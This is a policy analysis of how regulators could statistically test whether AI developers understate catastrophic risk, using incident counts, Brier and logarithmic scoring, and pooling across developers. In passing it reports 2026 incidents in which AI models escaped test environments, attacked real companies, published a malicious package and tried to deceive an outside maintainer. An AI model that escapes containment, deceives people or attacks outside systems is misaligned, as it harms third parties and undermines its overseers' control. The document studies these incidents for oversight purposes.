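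SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for what a developer must report. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or injury, as well as unauthorised access to model weights and deception of the developer. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Act's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

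The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe no deaths, injuries or access to a frontier model's weights. Anthropic's model did try to deceive an outside software maintainer, but not Anthropic itself. The count under SB 53 may therefore be zero.

A year with no critical incidents would leave the rate very uncertain. If the four developers together averaged three a year, there would still be a 5% chance of a year with none. The rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.75 a year for each developer, and exposing a developer with k = 3 would then take more than eleven years. If the rate were instead one every fifty years for each developer, which is also possible, it would take more than four centuries.

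Outsiders also could not break down the official count by developer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the state's yearly report on critical safety incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

Two proposals would bring the law closer to what scoring requires. According to CalMatters, the experts who advised California's governor recommend wider reporting of safety incidents and a deadline of 48 hours, instead of 15 days, for critical ones. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover many breaches but perhaps not all nine, because the Medicare portal held aggregate statistics and the Australian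 government said the model had not accessed any personal information.

A much looser definition would produce far more events. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. These included failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had 10,000 such incidents a year, each company would reach nine in about eight hours.

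That figure is of little use for judging risk forecasts. In one set of tests, where the tasks could not be completed without escaping the testing environment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. A developer that ran twice as many of these tests would record about twice as many attempts, even if its model were no more dangerous, so a forecast of the total would largely depend on how many tests the company planned to run.

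### Testing several developers at once

Suppose a regulator tests five developers separately, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If all five are accurate, the chance of flagging at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

With all twelve companies on METR's list, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. These figures assume that luck at one developer is independent of luck at another. They are also slightly too high, because the exact test's false alarm rate is usually below 5%. After nine years of the running example, when R = 3, the actual rate is 3.4% for each developer, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the five is 16%.

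A regulator could probably tolerate 23% if it responded to a flag by asking for the developer's internal records, but it could not if it responded by suspending the developer's right to deploy models.

The regulator can bring the overall rate back to about 5% by holding each of the five tests to 1%. The test then needs more events to flag anyone. In the sample-size formula, the 1.645 standard deviations that go with a 5% false alarm rate become 2.326, so the number of events needed rises by a factor of

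((2.326 + 0.842) / (1.645 + 0.842))² = 1.62

The increase is 62% for every k. At one event a year, exposing a developer with k = 3 now takes 14 years instead of about nine, and exposing one with k = 2 takes 29 years instead of 18. With twelve developers, each test would need a false alarm rate of about 0.4%, and the number of events needed would nearly double.

Testing several developers also makes it harder to catch every optimist. If all five have k = 3 and each test has 80% power, the chance of flagging all five is only 33%. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 96% power per test, which takes roughly 16 actual events per developer even at the ordinary 5% false alarm rate. Nine years would usually be enough to expose one optimistic developer, but a regulator testing all five over that period should expect to miss one.

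A regulator may therefore flag some of the five developers and clear the others even if all five are equally optimistic. The cleared developers could then cite their records as evidence that they forecast better, although they were only luckier.

### Can anyone measure skill at forecasting rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can tell honest from optimistic forecasts of events as rare as human extinction from AI. Their reasons are that no past events are similar enough to show that a forecaster's skill carries over, that the events are too rare for a score to reveal errors, and that the forecasts take too long to resolve.

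They illustrate the second problem with two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so it overstates the rarest risks. Being 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

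The example makes the task harder than necessary because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred and predict different sets of events, so luck on the other events outweighs that difference. An outsider could instead look only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts and count how many of those events happen. The true probabilities of these events average 0.5%, half the forecast. A Poisson test for too few events would have about 80% power after 2,000 of these forecasts, which would predict 20 events when only about ten would happen. Collecting that many takes about 200,000 forecasts in total, rather than a hundred million.

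Needing fewer forecasts does not help when the event is extinction, however. If a forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and the true risk is one in a million, it would take about 300 years without the event to show that 1% is too high.

The objection also concerns forecasters who overstate risk, whereas the worry about developers is that they understate it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scores are extremely sensitive to understatement, since one event that a forecaster had called impossible permanently ruins its logarithmic score. But this sensitivity helps only after an event has happened. Suppose again that a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when the truth is 1%. An outsider would need about three centuries to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, so in this case the objection applies to understatement too.

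For precursor events, the answer depends on how often they occur. A regulator willing to wait ten years has 80% power against k = 2 if a developer averages about 1.8 actual events a year, against k = 3 at about 0.9 a year, and against k = 10 at about one every three years. Below one event every three years, the objection holds in practice for all three values of k. At 1.25 events a year, the 2026 average when breaches disclosed together count as one, the regulator could detect gross optimism within ten years but would have only about 59% power against a developer that reported half its true risk (k = 2). For critical incidents as SB 53 defines them, the objection may hold even for k = 10.

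The problem of dissimilar events remains regardless. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good record on elections is no evidence of a forecaster's skill at predicting an alien landing. Similarly, ten years of accurate forecasts about breaches would not show that a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk was right. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, because success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. Precursor events lie between milestones and extinction. They can be frequent enough to score, but a developer would still need to argue separately that skill at forecasting breaches carries over to catastrophes.

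Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers don't have to wait for reliable probabilities. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. When a new technology poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he says, they can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome ("maximin"). He also thinks experts can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into steps that have precedents and multiplying the probabilities of those steps. The precedents include AI systems that have pursued the wrong goal and species that humans have wiped out.

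Experts can reason from Tokson's precedents, but the precedents don't show that anyone can do so accurately. He doesn't answer the argument about scoring, but his case for acting under uncertainty doesn't depend on an answer. That case bears on what a regulator should do while the record is too short to judge the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to maximin as a reason for restricting AI, because they think that people who want to limit others' freedom based on a risk estimate must justify the estimate. For the same reason, they set aside the possibility that forecasters understate the risk, since high estimates were the ones used to support restrictions in the debate they describe. But a developer that offers a low estimate to get permission to deploy is relying on that estimate, so by the same reasoning it should have to show that the estimate is not too low.

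A regulator that accepted this could assume that a developer is as overoptimistic as its record still allows. Suppose a developer's forecasts add up to one expected event over three years, and none happens. If k were 3, the chance of seeing no events would be 5%, so a k of 3 is still just plausible. If this developer then reported a 2% chance of a serious breach, a cautious regulator would prepare for 6%.

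## Does the Brier or the logarithmic score expose optimism sooner?

Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster reports 0% while another reports 25%. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) points out that the 0% forecast gets the better Brier score on average. Its expected score is worse than that of a forecast of the true probability by (0 − 0.10)² = 0.01, while the 25% forecast's is worse by (0.25 − 0.10)² = 0.0225. The ranking is the same if the true probability is 0.1% and the forecasts are 0% and 0.25%.

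If an event happens one time in ten, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25%, because the Brier score depends on absolute error and 0% is closer to 10%. The logarithmic score depends on relative error, so 25% does better. It is two and a half times too high, but 0% is infinitely too low, and its logarithmic score falls to minus infinity the first time the event happens. Jewson considers the 0% forecast a disaster, though he says his argument rests on intuition, not proof.

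He recommends judging forecasts by their likelihood, which is the probability they gave to everything that happened. Its logarithm is the total logarithmic score. He writes that the 25% forecast has the higher likelihood in every sample, but this is true only of samples with at least one event. Until the first event, the forecaster who reported 0% scores perfectly under both rules, so neither can expose the optimism. There is a 48% chance that the first seven trials pass without an event.

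The Brier score is still proper in this example, because an honest report of 10% would score better than either forecast. But both forecasts are wrong, and Wheatcroft (2019) notes in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that proper scores often rank the same two imperfect forecasts differently.

The disagreement matters to a regulator because the Brier score is lenient towards optimists. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that, for any event with a probability below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. A developer that reports a third of its risk has the same expected Brier penalty as one that reports about 1.7 times its risk. Under the logarithmic score, the equivalent overstatement for a rare event is 2.2 times the risk. For a developer that reports a tenth of its risk, the equivalent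 overstatements are 1.9 times the risk under the Brier score and 3.7 times under the logarithmic score.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that when two forecasts err by the same amount, the logarithmic score penalizes the more uncertain one less. For a rare event, that is the higher forecast. If the truth is 10%, for example, reports of 5% and 15% have the same expected Brier penalty, but the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.021 for 5% and 0.011 for 15%. The spherical score, another proper rule, tends to penalize the more uncertain forecast more, so it would be a poor choice for catching developers that report too low.

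The logarithmic score's larger penalty for optimism doesn't guarantee earlier detection, however, because luck also moves that score more. How much sooner it exposes an optimist depends on the mix of events and on how the outsider uses the scores.

### When all events are equally likely

In the earlier earthquake example, a rival forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a third of its true probability. The 95% interval that Serafini and colleagues used identified the true forecast as better 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the logarithmic score. Five developers with k = 3, each averaging one event a year, would produce the same counts in two years if their events were independent. Their forecasts would total 3.3 events, compared with an expected ten.

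Both scores use the same information. Let r be the probability that the low forecast gives each cell, R the total number of events it implies, and x the number that happen. The higher forecast gives each cell a probability of kr. Its lead over the low forecast, in total score, is

Brier: 2(k − 1)r × (x − (k + 1)R/2)

Log: ln k × (x − (k − 1)R/ln k)

The second line uses the rare-event approximation. Each lead is linear in the count, so the scores differ only in their units and in the count at which the two forecasts tie. With k = 3 and R = 3.3, this break-even count is 6.7 for the Brier score and 6.1 for the logarithmic score.

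When 12 earthquakes happen, the 95% interval for the expected number starts at 6.2. That is above the logarithmic score's threshold of 6.1 but below the Brier score's threshold of 6.7, so 12 earthquakes are enough under the logarithmic score, while the Brier score requires 13. The chance of exactly 12 is 9.5%, which accounts for the whole gap between 21% for the Brier score and 30% for the logarithmic score.

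Because events come in whole numbers, the gap between the two scores depends on the amount of data. Serafini and colleagues found no difference between them with 5,000 cells but a visible one with 20,000. The table gives the chance that each score identifies the higher forecast as the right one, with the simple count test for comparison.

| Expected actual events | Time for five developers | Brier interval | Logarithmic interval | Count test |
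|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 13% | 13% | 56% |
| 10 | 2 years | 21% | 30% | 78% |
| 20 | 4 years | 36% | 53% | 98% |

The logarithmic score has a lower break-even count, but it makes an accurate low forecast harder to vindicate. If the low forecast is correct and there are 20,000 cells, the Brier interval conclusively favours it 50% of the time, and the logarithmic interval only 35% of the time. A developer that really is safer than a sceptical outsider believes would therefore wait longer to prove it under the logarithmic score.

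The count test does much better than either interval because it only has to show that the low forecast is too low, and eight events are enough for that. The intervals must show that the true expected number of events is above the break-even count of 6.1 or 6.7. By the square-root formula, 80% power against k = 3 requires about 8.7 actual events for the count test, 40 for the logarithmic interval and 58 for the Brier interval.

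An outsider can also turn either score into a test based on the number of events. The outsider calculates how far an accurate developer could fall behind the higher forecast by bad luck, then flags only developers that fall further behind than 95% of accurate ones would. The higher forecast's lead rises steadily with the number of events under both scores, so the test flags a developer at eight events with either one. When all the events have the same probability, the choice of score matters much less than the choice of question.

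### When some events are much rarer than others

A real record would mix common events with rare ones. Suppose one kind of security incident has a true probability of 30% per forecast and another has 1%, and a developer reports half the true probability for both.

| Expected penalty per forecast | True 30%, reported 15% | True 1%, reported 0.5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0225 | 0.000025 | 900 |
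| Logarithmic | 0.072 | 0.0019 | 37 |

The common incident is 30 times as likely as the rare one, and the Brier penalty grows with the square of the probability, which gives the ratio of 900. The logarithmic penalty grows roughly in proportion to the probability, so each incident that happens has about the same influence on the total, whether it was common or rare.

This affects how soon the outsider can detect the optimism. Say the developer makes 10 forecasts of the common incident and 300 of the rare one. Its forecasts imply 1.5 incidents of each kind, but the true expected number is three of each. The outsider compares the developer's scores with those of a forecaster that reports probabilities twice as high, and sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

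Under the Brier score, each common incident adds 0.30 to the rival's lead and each rare one adds 0.01. It would take 30 rare incidents to make up for one missing common incident, so the test flags the developer if there are at least four common incidents, however many rare ones there are. Its power is 35%, the same as if the developer had never made the 300 rare forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a common incident adds 0.89 and a rare one adds 0.70. The power rises to about 45%, and the false alarm rate is slightly lower.

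Regulators usually care most about rare incidents, because these tend to be more severe. A developer could forecast common incidents accurately and be badly optimistic about rare ones, with little effect on its Brier score. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes the logarithmic score as more sensitive to small probabilities and so better suited to rare events.

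A general theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, also explains the logarithmic score's advantage. Among tests that choose between two fully specified hypotheses at a given false alarm rate, none has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores. In the running example with three events, the forecast with k = 3 leads by 3 × ln 3 − 2 = 1.30, and e^1.30 is 3.7, the likelihood ratio given earlier. A test on the Brier score can match this power when all the events are equally likely, but it cannot exceed it.

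*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares the ordinary logarithmic score with scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. In simulations with only about five observations expected in the extreme range, tests with the ordinary score had much more power when that range was far out in the tail, a result the paper explains with the lemma. These tests still had less power than the likelihood ratio test, because their threshold had to be estimated from the data. A regulator that wants to detect optimism about severe incidents should therefore be wary of giving those incidents extra weight in the score, even though that seems natural.

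In Wheatcroft's simulations of football matches, the logarithmic score also did better than the Brier score and the ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses. He generated results from known probabilities and checked how quickly each score identified the forecaster that had reported them. Football results are common events, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare ones, but it suggests that the logarithmic score's advantage doesn't depend on rarity alone.

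A practical limit of the lemma is that the outsider must specify the alternative in advance. The calculation above assumes that the developer halves all its probabilities. If the developer is accurate about common incidents and halves only the rare ones, the common incidents add noise, and a test of the rare ones alone would be better. Lerch and colleagues report that small errors in either hypothesis reduce power only slightly, but ignoring a whole category of optimism is a larger error.

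### The case against the logarithmic score

The most obvious problem with the logarithmic score is that a developer that reports 0% for an event gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, and no later forecasts can offset it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of how good forecasters write, used the Brier score. It describes forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% as "not uncommon" in its data and notes that a logarithmic score would require adjusting them.

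Even if no forecast is zero, one event can dominate a developer's record under the logarithmic score. Suppose a developer gives a breach a 0.01% chance when the true figure is 1%, and the breach happens. The developer falls behind an accurate forecaster by ln 100, or 4.6. A developer that understates risk by a factor of three (k = 3) and has one actual event a year falls behind by only 0.43 a year on average, so it would take about eleven years to fall as far behind as the first developer did with one breach. Under the Brier score, that breach would put the first developer only 0.02 behind.

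If the true probability was 1%, the large penalty is fair, since the breach was a hundred times more likely under the accurate forecast. But the outsider may have blamed the wrong developer for an attack, or counted an incident the forecast was never meant to cover. Under the logarithmic score, one such mistake could outweigh a decade of careful records. Serafini and colleagues mention the same weakness in earthquake forecasting, where a few observations can have too much influence on likelihood-based scores.

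They suggest that the logarithmic score may still suit forecasts that trigger alarms, where overconfidence can put lives at risk, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Forecasts of precursor events fall in the first group. The logarithmic score also had more reliable confidence intervals in their study. On a simulated map of Italy where probabilities varied by place, the usual bell-curve intervals were roughly reliable for the logarithmic score, but for the Brier score they were too narrow in some comparisons and too wide in others.

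A regulator could limit the logarithmic penalty for a single event by setting a minimum forecast. A minimum of 0.1% would cap the penalty at 6.9. But it would also make a very optimistic developer look less optimistic than it is. A developer that forecasts the chance of a breach every day for three years makes 1,095 forecasts. If each is at the minimum, they add up to 1.1 expected breaches, even if the developer believes there will be none. Fewer forecasts, each covering a longer period, would reduce this problem.

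The count test has neither problem, because every event adds one to the count whatever its forecast. For the same reason, it can miss a glaring error. Suppose a developer's record has R = 3 and four events, one of which the developer had called impossible. That event proves the forecast wrong, but the test doesn't flag the developer because four events are well below the threshold of seven. An outsider should therefore look at the likelihood ratio alongside the count, and check by hand any event that accounts for most of the ratio.

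A regulator should not judge developers only on the events that happened. Lerch and colleagues simulated a quantity that varies around a predictable value, and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" that always predicts far too high. Over all the data, the extremist's average logarithmic penalty was 5.90, against 1.22 for the perfect forecaster. When they scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with 1.88 against 2.30. Likewise, if a regulator reviewed forecasts only after breaches, a developer could do best by predicting a breach every time. Each quiet period carries little information, but the regulator needs to score these periods too, so that developers have no incentive to overstate or understate the risk.

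### Why ranking developers can undo honesty

Raw scores are a poor basis for a regulator's league table of developers because they depend heavily on how risky each developer is. An honest developer that faces events with a true probability of 25% and reports 25% gets an average Brier score of 0.19. A developer with a true probability of 8.3% that reports only a third of it gets 0.08, which is much better. The logarithmic score also favours the optimistic developer, at −0.32 against −0.56. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns against such comparisons between groups with different underlying risks, and adds that a low Brier score doesn't show good calibration.

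Forecasting tournaments adjust for question difficulty by comparing people who answered the same questions. Abaluck does this when he compares language models on ForecastBench using difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, though his proposal does not name a scoring rule for the validation events. The adjustment would work for his outside evaluators, who could all forecast the same events, but not for developers that forecast only their own incidents, because nobody else has answered their questions.

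Even if developers did forecast the same events, scoring them relative to one another could reward optimism. Earthquake researchers have used the parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters in effect bet against each other. If the event happens, each forecaster's score is the probability it gave the event divided by the average probability all forecasters gave, minus 1. If the event does not happen, the same formula uses the probabilities of no event. The scores always add up to zero.

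Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is proper with two forecasters but not with three or more. Suppose the true probability of an industry-wide incident is 10%, and an optimistic developer reports 2%, an honest one 10% and a cautious one 30%. On average, the optimist gains 0.040, the honest developer gains 0.013, and the cautious developer loses 0.053. The optimist does best because the average report, 14%, is above the true probability, so the further a developer goes below the average, the more it gains from the cautious one. If the average had been too low, the score would have rewarded exaggerating the risk.

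The results are worse still when researchers score each forecast against a fixed reference. In the map example, Serafini and colleagues used a reference forecast five times the true probability. The method identified the forecast set at a third of the true probability as better 33% of the time, and the true forecast less than 0.01% of the time. A regulator could easily create the same problem by choosing a deliberately cautious reference.

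Proper scores can also fail to encourage honesty if developers care about coming first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, adapted here to risk forecasts. One developer believes an incident has a 20% chance of happening, another believes it has a 10% chance, and whichever scores better wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the incident happens, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 5% instead would raise that to 80%, because it would then win if the incident did not happen.

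The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results said that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and had then picked the entry with the best chance of a prize. Developers competing for the safest-looking record would have a similar reason to study each other's forecasts, and when events are rare, they will usually improve their chance of winning by forecasting a lower risk than their rivals.

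Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where each score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. In the example above, the developer that believes the risk is 20% has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports honestly and 49.4% if it reports 5%. Honesty now pays, but only just, and the winner is close to random.

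One proposal for many events is to hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This almost always selects the most accurate forecaster if there are enough independent events, but rare events require a very large number. Suppose one developer reports the true probability of 25% and another reports a third of it. The honest developer has a 51.4% chance of winning each lottery, and would need about 900 events for an 80% chance of winning the prize. At the running example's four forecasts a year, that would take about 230 years.

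The lotteries also can't use the logarithmic score, because it has no lower limit and so can't produce valid probabilities of winning. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no competition, whatever its design, can both make honesty strictly best and always give the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic score the better chance of winning. A regulator that wants the logarithmic score's sensitivity to rare events therefore has to judge each developer separately, for example by comparing its forecasts with a fixed multiple of them.

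## Does pooling event types and developers shorten the wait?

Suppose five developers each report a third of their true risk, and each has one precursor event a year. An outsider could detect the optimism in about 1.7 years by pooling their records, compared with 8.7 years by testing any one developer alone. But the outsider couldn't tell from the pooled result which developer is optimistic, and the shorter wait assumes that incidents are independent, which many of the 2026 breaches were not.

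### What a pooled test can find

Pooling several types of event for one developer tests whether its forecasts are optimistic overall. If it reports a third of the true rate for weight thefts, breaches of other companies and attempts by its models to evade its controls, and each happens once a year, the 8.7 events needed for 80% power accumulate in about three years. If the test flags the developer, the result would not show which of the three forecasts was too low.

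Adding up developers' counts tests whether the industry as a whole is optimistic. In the five-developer example, the pooled reported count grows by 5/3 a year and the actual count by five, so 8.7 events take 1.74 years to accumulate (the exact test takes 1.8 years). This is a single test, so it doesn't need the stricter threshold that lengthens the wait to 14 years when a regulator tests five developers separately.

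The pooled test is quick only if most of the developers are optimistic. Suppose all five developers each forecast one event every three years. The accurate ones have events at that rate, but the optimistic ones have one a year.

| Optimistic developers out of five | Actual events divided by reported events | Years to 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
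| 1 | 1.4 | 28 |

If only one of the five developers is optimistic, pooling takes three times as long as testing that developer alone, and if two are, it saves almost no time. A regulator also could not fairly respond to a pooled result by scaling up everyone's forecasts. With two optimists, the industry has 1.8 times as many events as it forecast, so the regulator would nearly double the forecasts of the three accurate developers. Bayesian models offer a compromise by moving each developer's estimate only part of the way towards the industry average.

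In California, outsiders may have to pool developers, because the state's anonymised and aggregated incident reports would allow only an industry-wide test. They would also need the sum of the developers' forecasts for that test. If a regulator collected forecasts, it could publish the sum without revealing any individual developer's forecasts.

### When errors cancel

Pooling event types can hide a serious error. Suppose a developer forecasts four events of a common type and 0.5 of a rare type, when the true expected numbers are three and 1.5. The developer understates the rarer risk threefold, but both totals are 4.5, so the count test flags this developer only 4% of the time, which is its false alarm rate, and a longer record would not help.

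Calculating likelihood ratios by type does not help if the outsider then multiplies them. The product is 3^x · e^(−2R), where x and R are the totals, so only the pooled count matters again. The outsider needs a different alternative to accuracy, namely that the developer understates one type threefold and the outsider doesn't know which. The likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is the average of the ratios for the two types:

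½ × (3^a · e^(−8) + 3^b · e^(−1))

where a is the number of common events and b the number of rare ones. If two common and three rare events happen, the separate ratios are 0.003 and 9.9. Their product, 0.03, strongly favours accuracy, but their average is 5 to 1 in favour of optimism. The low count for the common type no longer cancels the high count for the rare one.

The table compares the power of the two methods, with thresholds that keep false alarms at or below 5%. The last two rows add a case with three types, each with a reported count of one.

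| The developer's errors | Pooled count | Averaged likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Two types: overstates the common one, understates the rare one threefold | 4% | 20% |
| Two types: understates both threefold | 92% | 90% |
| Three types: understates one threefold | 24% | 35% |
| Three types: understates all threefold | 79% | 73% |

Averaging reduces power by two to six percentage points against a developer that understates everything, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. But 20% power is still low, because the outsider expects only 1.5 rare events and no method can extract much information from so few.

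*High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) uses a test that fixes the total number of earthquakes and checks only how the forecast spreads them over places and magnitudes. In the two-type example, the developer's forecasts imply that 11% of events will be of the rare type, but the true share is 33%. After thirteen events, an outsider could flag the developer if at least four were rare. This would happen 4.8% of the time if the forecast share were right and 68% of the time at the true share. If the forecasts above cover three years, thirteen events would take about nine years. Averaged likelihood ratios would have a power of about 50% over the same period.

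A developer that understates every type of event by the same factor would pass this test, since its forecast of each type's share of the total would still be right. A developer that forecast rare events accurately but overstated common ones could fail it. A regulator would therefore have to run this test alongside the count test.

### Weighting questions on mixed topics

Forecasting tournaments also combine different kinds of events. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) analyses a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, competitors gave daily probabilities on hundreds of questions about subjects such as elections, military conflict and the spread of disease. Some questions stayed open for less than a week and others for months. The organisers averaged the daily Brier scores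 within each question before averaging across questions, so that every question counted equally regardless of how long it stayed open.

Developers' scores would need a similar rule, or a developer could dilute a bad forecast with hundreds of daily forecasts about something easy. Even with such a rule, a developer with fifty questions about minor breaches and two about weight theft would be judged mostly on minor breaches, so a regulator might want to weight types equally instead. In the two-type example, one rare event would then count as much as eight common ones. The power would rise from 4% to 24% when the errors cancel, but fall from 92% to 58% when the developer understates both types. Averaging likelihood ratios gains nearly as much power in the first case and loses much less in the second.

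Merkle and Hartman's main contribution is a way to break a weighted Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the overall frequency of events. Discrimination measures how much the frequency of events differs between forecast levels. Optimism should appear as miscalibration.

A related decomposition includes a simpler measure of bias, the squared difference between the average forecast and the overall frequency. It could be used to measure optimism, but Merkle and Hartman warn that it is often close to zero. If the average forecast is 50% for something that happens 40% of the time, the measure is only 0.02, summed over both outcomes. If a developer forecasts 1% for a rare event whose frequency is 3%, it is likewise only 0.0008. Overestimates and underestimates also cancel out,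 as they do in the pooled count.

Their worked example compares four forecasting systems on 76 questions. The bias measure was between 0.004 and 0.006 for all four, although miscalibration ranged from 0.136 to 0.198. The system with the best discrimination had the worst calibration and the worst overall score.

The method would also remove most of the evidence of overall optimism from risk forecasts. On mixed topics, "the first answer" has no consistent meaning, so Merkle and Hartman shuffle the order of each question's answers many times and average the results. With yes/no questions, this pushes the overall frequency towards one half whatever happened. The calculation would use an optimist's probability of the event, which is too low, about as often as their probability of no event, which is too high, so the errors would mostly cancel. Merkle and Hartman mention that coding each question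 by whether the status quo changed would keep the direction of the error. For risk forecasts, the harmful event is the change. Their method also works only when all competitors answer the same questions, as does the difficulty adjustment used in forecasting tournaments.

### When one fault causes many incidents

Suppose incidents always arrive in groups of three because each underlying fault causes three of them. If the expected number of incidents is m, the expected number of groups is m/3. The number of groups follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also m/3. Each group adds three incidents, which multiplies the variance by nine:

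variance = 9 × m/3 = 3m

If incidents were independent, the variance would be m. With three times that variance, an outsider needs three times as many incidents for the same power. When k = 3, the number needed rises from 8.7 to 26, and the wait for five developers grows from 1.7 years to about five years.

Ignoring the grouping would also raise the false alarm rate, as in the earlier example of paired incidents. Suppose the industry's forecasts add up to nine incidents. If incidents are independent, accurate developers would reach the ordinary threshold of 15 about 4% of the time. If incidents come in groups of three, the forecasts imply three groups, and five groups are enough to reach 15. The false alarm rate is then 18%.

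The 2026 breaches include a large group of this kind. The testing firm Irregular ran exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers. The test systems had internet access, though the developers believed they did not. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Meta's model exploited a weakness in one outside company's service. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's model guessed passwords in one of its three breaches and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the other developers' incidents involved the same security issues.

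Suppose Google and Meta had together forecast one event for the year, and an outsider tested that forecast. The answer depends on the unit.

| What the outsider counts | Events | Chance of at least this many if the forecast is accurate | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations breached | 4 | 1.9% | Yes |
| Tests that led to a breach, with Google's three breaches as one test | 2 | 26% | No |
| Underlying faults | 1 | 63% | No |

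Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues for the last of these, tracing the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and calling them "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replies that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

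Both are partly right. The shared fault made all the breaches more likely, so they are not independent evidence that several developers understate their risk. But the fault only opened a path to the internet, and each model still had to attack a real company. Irregular puts the breach rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a developer's number of breaches also depended on how many simulations it commissioned and how its models behaved.

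Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also fits badly with the idea of a single scenario, because its three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. In one, the target shared its name with a real website. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company. The incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation, so even for one developer the count could be one fault, three organisations or six runs.

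Outsiders may also learn that incidents share a cause only after they have counted them. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the four companies disclosed their incidents separately and that the press had treated them as separate breakouts for months. Someone who tested the industry in August would have had good reason to count them separately too. Readers of California's aggregated report could also miss a common cause, since SB 53 does not require the state to group incidents by cause.

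Incidents at different developers can also be linked more directly. OpenAI (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions during one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, two by an OpenAI model and 17 by another developer's model. In one of those two, the OpenAI model used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

### How much do incidents cluster?

To correct for grouping, an outsider needs the ratio of the count's variance to its mean, here called the clustering factor. It is 1 for independent incidents and 3 in the example above. If groups vary in size, the factor is larger than the average group size. When half of all faults cause one incident each and the other half cause five each, the average is three but the factor is 4.3, because the larger groups add most of the variance.

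There are two ways to estimate it. If the outsider knows which incidents share a cause, it is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of incidents. Two more breaches from Irregular's tests raise the 2026 tally from nine breached organisations to eleven breaches. OpenAI disclosed one in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the other, the company's fourth, which happened in January and was missed in its first search. The eleven breaches may involve fewer than eleven organisations, because different models attacked the same real website. Nine of the eleven happened in Irregular's tests: four at Anthropic, three at Google and one each at OpenAI and Meta.

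| How the outsider groups the eleven breaches | Clustering factor | Effective sample size | Years to test the industry for k = 3 at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1 | 11 | 0.8 |
| One group per developer in Irregular's tests, others separate | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
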